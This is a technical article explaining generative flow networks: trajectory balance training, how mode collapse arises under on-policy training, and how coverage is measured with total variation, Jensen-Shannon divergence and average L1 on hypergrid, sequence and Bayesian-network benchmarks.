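# Mode collapse, exploration and coverage measurement in generative flow network training

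## What a generative flow network is trained to do and how it can miss

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a machine-learning model that builds objects such as molecules, graphs or strings one piece at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score called the reward, so an object with twice the reward should appear twice as often. Trained GFlowNets often concentrate on some of the high-reward regions, or modes, and give others almost no probability, a failure known as mode collapse. Coverage is the extent to which the model gives each region a probability proportional to the region's total reward.

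Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), with drug discovery in mind. A laboratory can test many candidate molecules at once, but only for a few rounds, and the computed score used to choose them only roughly predicts the experimental result. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model that acts in steps, maximizes expected reward, so the best policy produces the same molecule every time. If the score is wrong about that molecule, the round is wasted. A GFlowNet is instead trained to sample in proportion to reward, which spreads the batch over many good candidates. In the paper's molecule experiment, the 1,000 best GFlowNet samples had an average pairwise Tanimoto similarity of 0.44 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.62 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.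 This is evidence that the best GFlowNet samples were more varied, but not that the model sampled molecules in proportion to reward.

In statistics, the goal is to sample in the right proportions. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Yoshua Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the reward is a prior probability times a likelihood, a correct GFlowNet draws from the Bayesian posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the established method for this, makes a long chain of small changes to one object and can take extremely long to cross from one mode to another. A GFlowNet shifts the computation to training, then builds each sample in a single pass.

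### Building an object step by step

A GFlowNet starts from an empty or minimal object, called the initial state, and at each step either makes one addition or stops. The partial objects are states, and the possible additions are arrows between them. Together they form a directed acyclic graph, in which every arrow runs one way and no sequence of additions leads back to an earlier state. A complete run from the initial state to a finished object x is called a path, written τ.

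One example is a two-by-two grid, a small version of the hypergrid benchmark from the first GFlowNet paper. The sampler starts in the lower left cell. At each step it moves one cell right, moves one cell up, or stops, and the cell where it stops is the finished object. The start cell and the cell diagonally opposite each have a reward R(x) of 45, and the two cells between them have 5 each. The rewards sum to 100, which is the partition function Z. The target distribution R(x)/Z is therefore 45 percent for each high-reward cell and 5 percent for each low-reward cell.

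The forward policy P_F gives the probability of each possible next step. Multiplying these along a path gives P_F(τ), the probability of the whole path. The terminal distribution, P_T(x), is the total probability of all paths that end at x. Two paths lead to the far cell (right then up, up then right), and one path leads to each of the others. A molecule can have a great many paths because its parts can be added in many orders.

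Simpler methods fail when several paths lead to the same object. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that a method that treats the graph as a tree, with a separate branch for every path, samples x in proportion to n(x)·R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths to x. In the grid, this method would sample the far cell 62 percent of the time and the start cell 31 percent. With molecules, its bias towards larger ones can grow exponentially with path length.

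The backward policy P_B removes the double counting. It gives the probability of each step in taking an object apart, so P_B(τ|x) is the fraction of x's reward assigned to path τ. A backward policy that gives all predecessors equal probability assigns half of the far cell's reward of 45 to each of its two paths.

### Trajectory balance

The word "flow" in the name comes from a picture of water in pipes. Suppose Z litres enter at the initial state and branch according to the forward policy. The amount running along path τ is then Z·P_F(τ). Counted from the other end, R(x) litres should arrive at x, and a share P_B(τ|x) of them should have come along τ. The two counts agree when

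Z·P_F(τ) = R(x)·P_B(τ|x).

*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) named the condition and turned it into a training objective. In the grid, a correct forward policy stops at once with probability 0.45 and moves right or up with probability 0.275 each. From the right or upper cell, it continues to the far cell with probability 0.818. For either path to the far cell, the left side of the condition is 100 × 0.275 × 0.818 = 22.5, which is half of 45, as required.

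Balance on every path is enough to make the sampler correct, and the proof takes three lines. Fix an object x and sum the condition over all paths that end there:

- The left side becomes Z·P_T(x). The right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of the paths to x sum to 1. So Z·P_T(x) = R(x).
- Summing this over all objects gives Z = Σ R(x), because the terminal probabilities also sum to 1.
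- Dividing, P_T(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the target distribution.

Z is unknown beforehand, so the sampler learns an estimate of it as one extra parameter. If balance holds on every path, that estimate must equal the true value.

During training the condition does not hold, and the residual, log[Z·P_F(τ) / (R(x)·P_B(τ|x))] with the current estimate in place of Z, measures how far a path is from satisfying it. The trajectory balance loss is the square of the residual. A positive residual means the path has too much probability, and a negative one means it has too little. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) call these cases over-allocation and under-allocation in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*. They add that the sign has the same meaning for the finished object if the residuals on all its paths share that sign and the estimate of Z is correct. If the estimate is wrong, a path's residual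 can be zero even when the object's probability is far from its target.

Three related losses enforce the same flows on smaller pieces of the graph. Flow matching, the original objective, requires the flow into each state to equal the flow out. Detailed balance, from *GFlowNet Foundations*, requires the forward and backward policies to agree on every step, given a learned flow for each state. Subtrajectory balance applies the condition to any stretch of a path, from a single step to the complete path. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to reduce the large variance of trajectory balance. Trajectory balance has the advantage of faster correction, because a reward at the end of a path affects the first step immediately, while the step-by-step losses need repeated visits to pass its effect back.

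The reward alone does not determine the forward policy. If the backward policy always steps from the far cell to the right cell, the resulting forward policy moves right half the time and up only 5 percent of the time, but the terminal distribution is the same as before. Once the backward policy is fixed, only one forward policy minimizes the loss. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) relies on this uniqueness for its method. The choice of backward policy does not affect coverage at the optimum, though it can change how fast training gets there.

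### The reward exponent

Experimenters often train on a power of the reward, R(x)^β, rather than the reward itself, and use the exponent β to control how selective the sampler is. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues used β = 4 in their molecule experiment and saw the sampled rewards shift upwards, as expected. Whitammer and colleagues tried values from 4 to 16 on molecules and settled on 3 for strings. When an exponent is used, R(x) in the formulas means the reward after the exponent is applied.

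Raising the reward to an exponent β changes the target distribution, and therefore what counts as a missed mode. In the grid, β = 4 increases the ratio between good and poor cells from 9 to 1 to 6,561 to 1, and each poor cell's target probability falls from 5 percent to less than 0.01 percent. The exponent also widens the gap between good objects. If one molecule scores 10 and another 8, the first should appear 1.25 times as often at β = 1, about 2.4 times as often at β = 4, and about 36 times as often at β = 16. A sampler trained at β = 16 may therefore be correct even if it hardly ever produces the second molecule.

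### The full-support theorem and its gap

Trajectory balance has to hold on every path, but there are usually far too many paths to check. Training therefore samples paths from a behaviour distribution and lowers the average loss, which is the squared residual, on them. Suppose all rewards are positive and the behaviour distribution has full support, meaning that it gives every complete path a probability above zero. If the expected loss is exactly zero, the terminal distribution equals the target. Squared residuals cannot be negative, so their average with positive weights can be zero only if every residual is zero. Trajectory balance then holds on every path, and the three-line proof applies.

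The theorem allows almost any behaviour distribution. Training may be on-policy, with paths sampled from the current forward policy, or off-policy, with paths from another source. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues had already proved a version for flow matching, assuming the network is flexible enough to represent the correct flows. In their molecule experiment, they mixed the forward policy with 5 percent uniformly random steps.

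The gap is between the expected loss and a finite run of training. The molecule problem had up to 10^16 states, and training used at most a million molecules, or one for every ten billion states. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that even a full-support distribution visits only a subset of paths in finite time, and warned that the current forward policy could miss modes because it might not have "sufficient effective support". Random steps restore full support in theory. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoid What You Know* that these steps may help little when the sampler has nearly collapsed onto a few modes, because both the forward policy and the random steps can then give the unvisited modes negligible probability.

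Each training update directly corrects only the sampled paths. Because the policy is a neural network, the update also changes the probabilities of paths that training never visits. If the modes share some structure, this generalization can put probability on a mode before training has sampled a path to it. *GFlowNet Foundations* states that if the modes lie at random, a GFlowNet should do little better than Markov chain Monte Carlo, since training would have to visit every area to learn its reward.

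### Three ways to miss

To compare failures one needs a distance between the terminal distribution and the target. Total variation distance (TV) is half the summed absolute difference between the two:

TV = ½ Σ |P_T(x) − R(x)/Z|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no object. The table shows the four-cell grid under three faulty samplers, and its last row gives the expected loss on the paths used for training.

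| | Target | Mode never found | Mode given too much | Probability on poor objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start cell | 0.45 | 0.818 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Right cell | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Upper cell | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Far cell | 0.45 | 0.000 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Estimate of Z | 100 | 55 | 100 | 180 |
| TV | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Expected loss | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.27 | 0 |

The first faulty sampler has never found the far cell. It trains on its own paths, and from the right or upper cell it continues only once in a million times. Its behaviour distribution still has full support, so the theorem's condition holds, but a run of a million paths has only about a one in six chance of reaching the far cell. The sampler draws the other three cells in the correct proportions to one another, and its estimate of Z has settled at 55, the sum of the rewards seen so far. The residual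 on the start cell is therefore zero, although that cell has almost twice the probability it should have. The paths to the far cell have a large negative residual, about −15, but it adds almost nothing to the average loss because the sampler almost never takes them. The theorem applies only when the loss is exactly zero, and a sampler with a loss of 0.00004 can still miss half of the good objects. A sampler that trains on its own paths can stay in this state for a long time because it corrects only the paths it takes.

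In the next column, the model has found both modes but gives the start cell 70 percent of the probability and the far cell 20 percent. Each differs from its target by 0.25, and half the sum of these differences gives a TV of 0.25. Here the residuals do show the fault, since they are +0.44 on the start cell and −0.81 on the far cell's paths, and training visits both often. *Avoid What You Know* shows a larger case with a target of two concentric rings. A GFlowNet trained with some random exploration put most of its probability on the nearer ring and too little on the farther one. This failure differs from the first only in degree, because training stops visiting a mode if its probability is low enough.

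The last sampler spreads too much of its probability over poor objects. Suppose it trains only on a stored set of good examples, in this case paths to the start cell and the far cell. If it gives each of these cells probability 0.25 and estimates Z as 180, it satisfies balance on every training path, because 180 × 0.25 = 45. Half of its output is then poor, compared with a tenth under the target. Any estimate of 90 or more also satisfies balance if each good cell has probability 45 divided by that estimate, and the leftover probability can be split among the poor cells in any way, so the correct value of 100 can't be determined from the data. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described this problem for data sets that contain only high-reward objects, and their remedy is to add training paths from a distribution with full support.

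The sampler closest to the target is the only one of the three with a noticeable training loss. This is partly because of the choice of training paths and partly because the loss measures relative errors, while TV measures absolute ones. Doubling the probability of a poor cell adds as much to the loss on a single path as doubling that of a good one, but moves far less probability. A list of modes found would mislead in another way, since the second and third samplers would each find every mode within a few dozen draws. TV detects all three failures but doesn't distinguish between them, and the values 0.45 and 0.40 here come from nearly opposite faults. It also requires the terminal probability of every object, which researchers can calculate or estimate only on benchmarks small enough to list in full.

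## Measuring coverage when every object can be listed

Counting samples gives only an estimate of the terminal distribution, and a poor one for objects the sampler rarely produces. On a small problem, a program can calculate the distribution exactly from the forward policy. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) describes the calculation, and *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) uses it on grids of up to a million cells.

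### Passing probability through the graph

The program gives the initial state an arrival probability of 1. It then works through the other states in an order that puts each one after all its predecessors. Such an order always exists because the graph has no cycles. The probability A(s′) of arriving at a state s′ is a sum over its predecessors s:

A(s′) = Σ A(s)·P_F(s′|s).

The terminal probability of an object is the probability of arriving there times the probability of stopping there.

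This example uses a three-by-three grid with the same right, up and stop actions as before. The four corners have a reward of 20 each and the other five cells have 4 each, so Z is 100. We assume an untrained sampler chooses with equal probability among the available actions. It can't move right from the last column or up from the top row, so in the far corner it can only stop. The table lists each cell as (column, row), with the start at (0,0).

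| Cell | Arrival | Chance of stopping there | Terminal probability | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.20 |
| (1,0) and (0,1), each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.04 |
| (2,0) and (0,2), each | 1/9 | 1/2 | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| (1,1) | 2/9 | 1/3 | 0.074 | 0.04 |
| (2,1) and (1,2), each | 7/54 | 1/2 | 0.065 | 0.04 |
| (2,2) | 7/54 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.20 |

The centre cell receives probability 1/9 from the cell below it and 1/9 from the cell to its left, for a total of 2/9, and a third of that stops there. Six paths lead to the far corner, but the arrival probabilities of its two neighbouring cells already include all six, so the program never follows the paths one at a time.

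Comparing the last two columns gives a TV of 0.36. The start cell and the five poor cells together have 0.36 too much probability, and the other three corners have 0.36 too little. The sampler reaches every corner but stops too often at the start, where it has its first chance to stop.

The program handles each state and each arrow once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of states plus arrows, regardless of the number of paths. On a 128×128 grid, about 10^75 paths lead to the far corner, but the grid has only 16,384 cells and fewer than 49,000 possible actions. The other half of the comparison, R(x)/Z, requires the reward of every object.

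Calculating P_T(x) for a single object takes less computation, because only the states on paths to that object matter. If the object is a graph with 20 edges and the sampler adds edges one at a time, those states are the graph's subgraphs. There are about a million of them, however many graphs exist in total. When the whole space is too large to list, researchers can still calculate P_T(x) for chosen objects, but they cannot calculate TV.

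### Scoring the difference

Many papers report the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead of TV or beside it. It is built from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is the average, under P, of the log ratio between two distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the target first, it is infinite if the sampler gives any rewarded object a probability of exactly zero. With the sampler first, it stays finite, and is only log 4, or 1.39, for a sampler that has kept one of four equal modes. The JSD avoids the choice by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

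JSD = ½ KL(target‖M) + ½ KL(P_T‖M).

With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.693, for distributions that share no object. The untrained sampler on the three-by-three grid scores 0.079.

The JSD penalizes a missing mode more heavily than TV does. Of the three faulty samplers on the four-cell grid, the one that missed the far cell has a JSD of 0.189 (TV 0.45), the one that favoured poor cells has 0.102 (TV 0.40), and the one with both modes in the wrong proportions has 0.038 (TV 0.25). Reporting both therefore gives some idea of the kind of fault, which TV alone does not.

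Another common score is the average L1 distance, which divides the summed absolute difference by the number of objects n:

average L1 = (1/n) Σ |P_T(x) − R(x)/Z| = 2·TV/n.

On the three-by-three grid, the average L1 is 0.72/9, or 0.080. It ranks samplers on a given grid in the same order as TV, but its scale changes with the size of the grid.

### The test domains

The hypergrid is the most common test. It extends the small grids above to D dimensions with side length H, which gives H^D cells, and each move adds 1 to one coordinate. In the version that Whitammer and colleagues use, every cell has a base reward of R0. A cell receives 0.5 more if every coordinate lies in the first or last quarter of its range, and a further 2 if every coordinate lies between 10 and 20 percent of the way in from an end. Each corner therefore has one high-reward region, which gives 4 modes in two dimensions and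 16 in four.

R0 determines how much reward lies between the corners. On the 128×128 grid, the cells outside the corner regions hold 24 percent of the total reward at R0 = 0.1, but 0.4 percent at 0.001 and 0.04 percent at 0.0001. A low R0 makes the problem harder, because a sampler that learns to avoid low-reward cells also learns not to cross them. Distance adds to the difficulty, because the next corner region begins 96 moves from the start. If a sampler chose its actions at random, fewer than one in 10^16 runs would make 96 moves before stopping.

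In a lazy random walk, another way of moving on a grid, the walker moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is at each step. Its position after a fixed number of steps is the finished object. Because the walker can stay put, a walk of fixed length can end at an odd or an even distance from the start. The state must include the step number, since otherwise the walker could return to an earlier state. A walk of T steps on n cells therefore has at most (T+1)·n states, few enough for an exact calculation even when the number of paths is very large.

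Researchers choose targets for the walk that are easy to check by eye. Rings places the reward on concentric circles, so the walker must cross a low-reward gap to get from one circle to the next. 8 Gaussians places eight equal peaks around the starting point. Whitammer and colleagues used a continuous form of 8 Gaussians, with the peaks at a distance of 2 from the origin and a standard deviation of 0.25. The objects in a continuous space cannot be listed, so they compared 2,560 samples with the target instead of calculating the terminal distribution.

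In the bit sequence task, from the *Trajectory balance* paper, the sampler appends bits or blocks of bits until the string reaches a fixed length. The experimenter makes a list of target strings by randomly joining words from a small vocabulary, and a string's reward falls exponentially with its distance from the nearest target. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, object that this reward has less structure than it seems to. With the words 01 and 10 and the targets 010101, 101010 and 100110, the string 011001 uses the same words but has a reward of e^−2, about 0.14, compared with 1 for a target, so learning the vocabulary is not enough for a network to identify the targets.

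They replaced it with balanced-parenthesis sequences. Here 0 is an opening bracket, 1 is a closing bracket, and only full-length strings whose brackets match receive a substantial reward. The number of such strings of length 2N is the Catalan number

C_N = (2N)! / ((N+1)!·N!).

This gives 1,430 strings at length 16, 208,012 at length 24 (the paper's table mistakenly lists 2,674,440, the count for length 28) and about 1.3 trillion at length 48. The sampler adds one bit at a time and may stop at any length, so it can easily stop too early. If it chose at random among 0, 1 and stop, it would produce a full-length balanced string about once in 30,000 runs at length 16 and once in 60 billion at length 48.

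There are 131,071 strings of up to 16 bits and more than 10^14 of up to 48 bits. Bits are added only at the end, so each string has only one path and its terminal probability is easy to calculate at either length. However, the full comparison across all strings is practical only at length 16. Malek and colleagues instead drew 16,000 sequences at each length and used them to estimate the probability of generating a balanced string.

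Niu and colleagues applied the exact calculation to nucleotide strings and to small molecules assembled from blocks. Their sampler fills empty positions in any order, so it can reach the same string by many paths. With eight positions and four letters, there would be 65,536 finished strings and 40,320 orders for filling each, or 2.6 billion paths. There would be only 390,625 strings in total, partial and finished, because each position holds one of the four letters or is empty.

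Learning the structure of a Bayesian network is the most realistic of the standard domains. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct dependencies between them. The sampler begins with no arrows, adds one at a time without closing a cycle, and may stop at any point. The reward is the joint probability of the graph and a data set, so the target is the posterior distribution over graphs. Whitammer and colleagues generated each data set from a random network and limited it to 100 observations so that many graphs would remain plausible. More data would not separate all of them, because different graphs can imply the same conditional independences.

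Whitammer and colleagues did the exact calculation only for graphs of up to five nodes. It requires the network's output at every graph, and the number of graphs rises from 25 at three nodes to 543 at four, about 29,300 at five, 3.8 million at six, more than a billion at seven, and about 4×10^18 at ten. At a million graphs a second, ten nodes would take more than 130,000 years.

### How the average L1 distance misleads

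Malek and colleagues trained GFlowNets with trajectory balance on hypergrids of several sizes, with R0 at 0.0001, and reported a "smoothed ℓ1 distance" for each. On-policy training is no more accurate on the 128×128 grid than on the 32×32 grid, although the reported distance falls sixteenfold, from 1460×10^−6 on the smaller grid to 91.6×10^−6 on the larger. The drop disappears when the distances are converted to TV. The last column below gives the TV, calculated here by multiplying the reported distance by the number of cells and dividing by 2.

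| Grid | Cells | Reported distance, on-policy (×10^−6) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 1460 | 0.75 |
| 64×64 | 4,096 | 366 | 0.75 |
| 80×80 | 6,400 | 234 | 0.75 |
| 96×96 | 9,216 | 163 | 0.75 |
| 128×128 | 16,384 | 91.6 | 0.75 |
| 144×144 | 20,736 | 72.3 | 0.75 |
| 4×4×4×4 | 256 | 113 | 0.01 |
| 8×8×8×8 | 4,096 | 417 | 0.85 |
| 16×16×16×16 | 65,536 | 28.6 | 0.94 |

A sampler that has found only one of four equal modes has a TV of 0.75, because three quarters of the target probability lies elsewhere. The TV is 0.75 on all six two-dimensional grids. On the four-dimensional grid of side 16 it is 0.94, or 15/16, the score for finding one mode out of 16. Malek and colleagues say that on-policy training struggles to escape the first mode.

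The conversion assumes that the reported distance is an average over cells. Malek and colleagues give no formula, but the fit to their numbers makes any other reading unlikely. With an average, one lost pattern explains all six two-dimensional results to three significant figures. A sum of 0.00146 would instead mean an almost perfect sampler, which contradicts their description.

The small spread between runs supports the same reading. On the 128×128 grid, the standard deviation over three runs was less than a thousandth of a percent of the mean. TV varies this little when a sampler is confined to one corner region. If the sampler gives every cell there at least its target probability, TV equals the probability missing from the other corners, however unevenly the sampler distributes the surplus. TV therefore measures how much the sampler has missed, but depends little on how well it has learned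 the corner it samples.

The largest possible average L1 distance is 2/n, where n is the number of objects. This maximum is 1953×10^−6 on the 32×32 grid but only 122×10^−6 on the 128×128 grid, so the average distance can rank samplers on different grids in the wrong order. For example, it is 113×10^−6 for a nearly correct sampler on the 4×4×4×4 grid, but only 91.6×10^−6 for a sampler on the 128×128 grid that has lost three out of four modes. Average L1 distances can be compared across grid sizes only after each is multiplied by n.

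### From small domains to large ones

When the score is exact, a poor result on a small domain is strong evidence of a real failure. The 32×32 grid has only 1,024 cells, so neither the size of the space nor measurement error can explain a TV of 0.75. A small domain can also help distinguish a training fault from a network too weak to represent the target. In the Bayesian-network experiments of Whitammer and colleagues, on-policy trajectory balance had an average JSD of 0.022 at three nodes, 0.123 at four and 0.277 at five. If the whole error came from missing graphs, these values would correspond to losing about 6, 31 and 60 percent of the posterior. Off-policy training with the same loss and the same kind of network stayed below 0.001 at every size, so the network could represent the posterior but the on-policy runs failed to learn it.

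Success on a small domain is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one. On the 128×128 grid, Whitammer and colleagues trained on a million paths, or about 61 for every cell. In the molecule experiment of the first GFlowNet paper, training reached only a tiny fraction of the states. A method can do well on the grid by returning often enough to every region, but on the molecules it has to put the right probability on regions it has never visited.

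The exact score also helps with tuning. Whitammer and colleagues searched for the learning rates that gave the lowest JSD on the 128×128 grid, then selected the final settings by the JSD over the whole of training. With these settings and R0 = 0.001, trajectory balance found all four modes, whereas the on-policy runs of Malek and colleagues on a grid of the same size kept one. The lower R0 used by Malek and colleagues may explain part or all of the difference. Nobody can tune this way on a large problem, because the JSD is unavailable there, so a benchmark result obtained with such tuning is closer to a method's best performance than to what a user should expect.

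The small domains are also unusually regular. Every corner of a hypergrid has the same pattern of rewards, and in the parenthesis task, the rule that 0 should follow a balanced but unfinished string covers many states. Malek and colleagues say a network can learn this rule and apply it to strings it was not trained on. There may be no similar rule for real molecules. Niu and colleagues, whose methods did well on the exact scores, warn that training may still get trapped in local optima when the state space is very large.

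These domains are still the usual tests. *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) uses hypergrids, biological and molecular sequences, and Bayesian networks. But experiments in these domains don't always measure coverage. Malek and colleagues ran the Bayesian-network task with up to 13 nodes, where there are about 10^31 graphs, and scored the samplers against the single graph that had generated the data. They counted the wrong, missing and reversed arrows, and measured how well the predicted arrow probabilities separated real arrows from absent ones. A sampler that produced only the generating graph would get a perfect score on both measures, even if it missed most of the posterior.

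## How training on the sampler's own output loses modes

A sampler that trains on-policy produces its own training data, so each update corrects the paths in the current batch and also changes which paths the next batch will contain. As a result, a run can settle on one corner region of a grid and stay there, as the on-policy runs of Malek and colleagues did.

### The feedback loop

Early in training the policy is close to random, and the first good objects it produces are those it can reach in few steps or through likely steps. A random policy usually gives such an object too little probability for its reward, so the residual is negative and the update raises the probability of the path. The next batch contains more paths to the same region, and the residuals there shrink towards zero. Since probabilities sum to 1, other paths must become less likely, including those that lead to modes the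 sampler has not yet found. Training then samples and corrects these paths less often.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, write the effect as a sum. Let A be the set of paths to easily reached modes, B the set of all other paths, and Q the behaviour distribution. Then

expected loss = Q(A)·(average loss on A) + Q(B)·(average loss on B).

Training fits the easy paths first, so the first term goes to zero. The remaining term is the loss on the hard paths multiplied by Q(B), the probability of sampling one of them. Their contribution to the gradient shrinks by the same factor.

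The residual on a neglected mode grows as the sampler visits it less often, but too slowly to make up for the lost visits. Suppose the sampler has learned one mode and reaches a second mode, which has the same reward, with probability p. The residual on the second mode is about log p. If p falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the residual triples in size, from −4.6 to −13.8, while visits become 10,000 times rarer. The expected update towards the second mode is therefore about 3,300 times smaller.

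In *Mixture of GFlowNets*, Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) describe this limit using a reachable set, the objects that the current policy produces with probability at least ε, a small threshold. Because the probabilities along a path multiply, a path with six steps of 1 percent probability each has a one in 10^12 chance of being sampled. The expected number of paths needed to hit a mode outside this set grows as 1/ε.

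Larger batches help little, because the extra paths come from the same distribution. On a genome-design task with 1,024 optima, Younis and colleagues ran 64 learners that averaged their gradients, which amounts to one sampler with a batch 64 times larger, and these learners found 20 percent of the optima. When the 64 learners trained independently on the same total number of paths, they did not all miss the same optima, and they found 31 percent.

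### A chain with a large reward at each end

Malek and colleagues show the loop in a problem that can be worked by hand. The sampler moves along a chain of 100 states. At each state it either exits, which makes that state the finished object, or advances to the next. The first and last states have a reward of 101, and the 98 states between them have a reward of 1. The rewards sum to Z = 300, so the correct probability of exiting at the first state is 101/300, or 0.337. The policy is a table with one adjustable number per state rather than a neural network, so training cannot generalize from one state to another.

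An untrained policy that is equally likely to exit or advance at each step reaches the far end with probability 0.5^99, or about 1.6 × 10^−30. Malek and colleagues report that on-policy training found the far end after roughly 190,000 paths. That is far too few to expect success at the initial probability, so training must have greatly raised the probability along the way.

During the first updates, the policy is still close to untrained, and the residuals average zero when the estimate of Z is about 40. The start then receives 40 × 0.5 = 20, which is less than its reward of 101, so its residual is negative and the updates make exiting there more likely. The next four states have too much probability. The second state, for example, receives 40 × 0.25 = 10, but its reward is 1. The updates reduce this excess by making the sampler less likely to leave the start and less likely to exit once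 it reaches the second state.

These two changes have opposite effects on exploration. The first keeps more paths at the start, which is the feedback loop again, while the second sends the paths that leave further along the chain. States from the sixth onwards have less probability than they should, given their reward of 1, and each exit there raises the chance of advancing at every earlier state. Every path to the far end passes through those earlier states, so its probability rises before training has sampled it. The chain has no other form of generalization, and without this one the sampler would never find the second mode.

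The table shows idealized progress, in which training has balanced the start and some number of the low-reward states, and the probability beyond them is negligible.

| Low-reward states in balance | Estimate of Z | Exit probability at the start | Paths that reach the last balanced state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 0.990 | 1 in 102 |
| 10 | 111 | 0.910 | 1 in 111 |
| 50 | 151 | 0.669 | 1 in 151 |
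| 98 | 199 | 0.508 | 1 in 199 |
| 98 and the far end | 300 | 0.337 | 101 in 300 |

The exit probability at the start state first climbs well above its correct value. Until training has balanced more than ten low-reward states, fewer than one path in ten leaves the start state, so most of the training data repeats what the sampler has already learned. However, one path in every 100 to 200 still reaches the edge of the balanced region, wherever that edge is, and paths advance from each untrained state beyond it half the time. Once all 98 low-reward states are balanced except the last, where a path still exits or advances with equal probability, about one path in 400 reaches the far end. Actual training does not pass through exactly these stages, and the number of paths it needs also depends on the learning rate and batch size.

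The reward of the intermediate states largely determines how many paths reach the far end. If that reward were 0.01 instead of 1, a sampler that had balanced all 98 intermediate states would leave the start in only 1 percent of its paths and reach the last of these states about once in 10,000. Malek and colleagues give this low intermediate reward as the main reason training fails to reach the far end, and they varied R0 on the hypergrid to test the explanation. Their on-policy run had still not converged after 200,000 paths, even though it had found the far end.

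The chain is easier to explore than a branching graph in one respect. It has only one direction to explore, so every path that goes beyond the known region leads toward the missing mode, whereas most such paths in a branching graph lead somewhere else.

### Why the loss does not reveal the collapse

Suppose a target has four modes, each with total reward R, and the sampler produces objects only from the first, in proportion to their rewards. As with the missing far cell on the four-cell grid, the estimate of Z settles at the reward found so far, here R, and the residual is zero on every path the sampler visits. The true Z is 4R, so the estimate of log Z is too low by log 4, or 1.39, but the loss on the training paths does not reveal the error.

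Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove a general version in *Boosted GFlowNets*. If the expected on-policy loss is exactly zero, the sampler matches the reward of every object it can produce and in effect assigns a reward of zero to the rest. If the objects it can produce hold a fraction f of the total reward, the learned log Z is too low by log(1/f) and the total variation distance is 1 − f. Neither number can be calculated from the training data, because f depends on the rewards of objects the sampler has never produced.

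In practice the missing modes have a tiny probability, not a probability of zero, and the loss is small but positive. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound for this case. Let P*(τ) = R(x)·P_B(τ|x)/Z be the probability that a path would have under a correct sampler. For trajectory balance, the bound is

KL(P_T‖target) + KL(target‖P_T) ≤ c·√(C·L).

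Here L is the expected squared residual, and c is the sum of |P_F(τ) − P*(τ)| over all paths, which is at most 2. The coverage ratio C is the largest value, over all paths, of a path's share of c divided by its probability under the behaviour distribution. C is large if training rarely samples the paths on which the sampler is most wrong.

The four-mode example shows how much C matters. If each mode has a single path and the sampler gives each of the three missing modes a probability of one in a million, the loss L is only 0.0006, but C is about 167,000 and the bound is 14.7. The left-hand side is actually 10.4, so the sampler is about as bad as the bound suggests. If the training paths had come evenly from all four modes, the same loss would have guaranteed a value below 0.07.

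If training never samples a missing path, C is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that C cannot be calculated on a real problem, because the calculation requires the target distribution.

### Correcting errors and avoiding them

A sampler can lower its expected loss by correcting the residuals on the paths it takes, or by no longer taking the paths with large residuals. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues show that the gradient splits into one term for each. Write L(τ) for the loss on a path and ∇ for the derivative with respect to the parameters. The behaviour distribution Q depends on the same parameters, so the product rule gives

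∇ Σ Q(τ)·L(τ) = Σ Q(τ)·∇L(τ) + Σ L(τ)·∇Q(τ).

Since ∇Q = Q·∇log Q, both sums are averages over sampled paths:

∇E[L] = E[∇L] + E[L·∇log Q].

The first term, the semi-gradient, changes the residuals with the distribution over sampled paths held fixed. The second, the score term, treats the residuals as fixed and moves probability towards paths with a lower loss.

For an under-allocated mode, the two terms have opposite effects. On-policy, Q is the forward policy, and ∇L equals 2δ·∇log P_F, where δ is the residual. Gradient descent therefore weights ∇log P_F by −2δ from the first term and −δ² from the second. With a residual of −13.8, these weights are +27.6 and −191, so the semi-gradient would make the missing mode more likely, but the full gradient would make it less likely. If the rest of the sampler is close to balance, the full gradient raises a mode's probability only when its residual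 lies between −2 and 0, so a mode with less than about a seventh of its target probability would become even less likely.

Standard training keeps only the semi-gradient. The program draws a batch of paths, treats the batch as fixed and differentiates the loss on it, so the score term never enters the calculation. This is better than using the full gradient, which fails to reach the correct solution in a two-path example by Dall'Antonia and colleagues. Their own method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, restores the score term with its sign reversed, but only for under-allocated paths. The feedback loop remains without the score term, because the semi-gradient is still an average over the paths that the sampler produces.

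### The divergence that on-policy training minimizes

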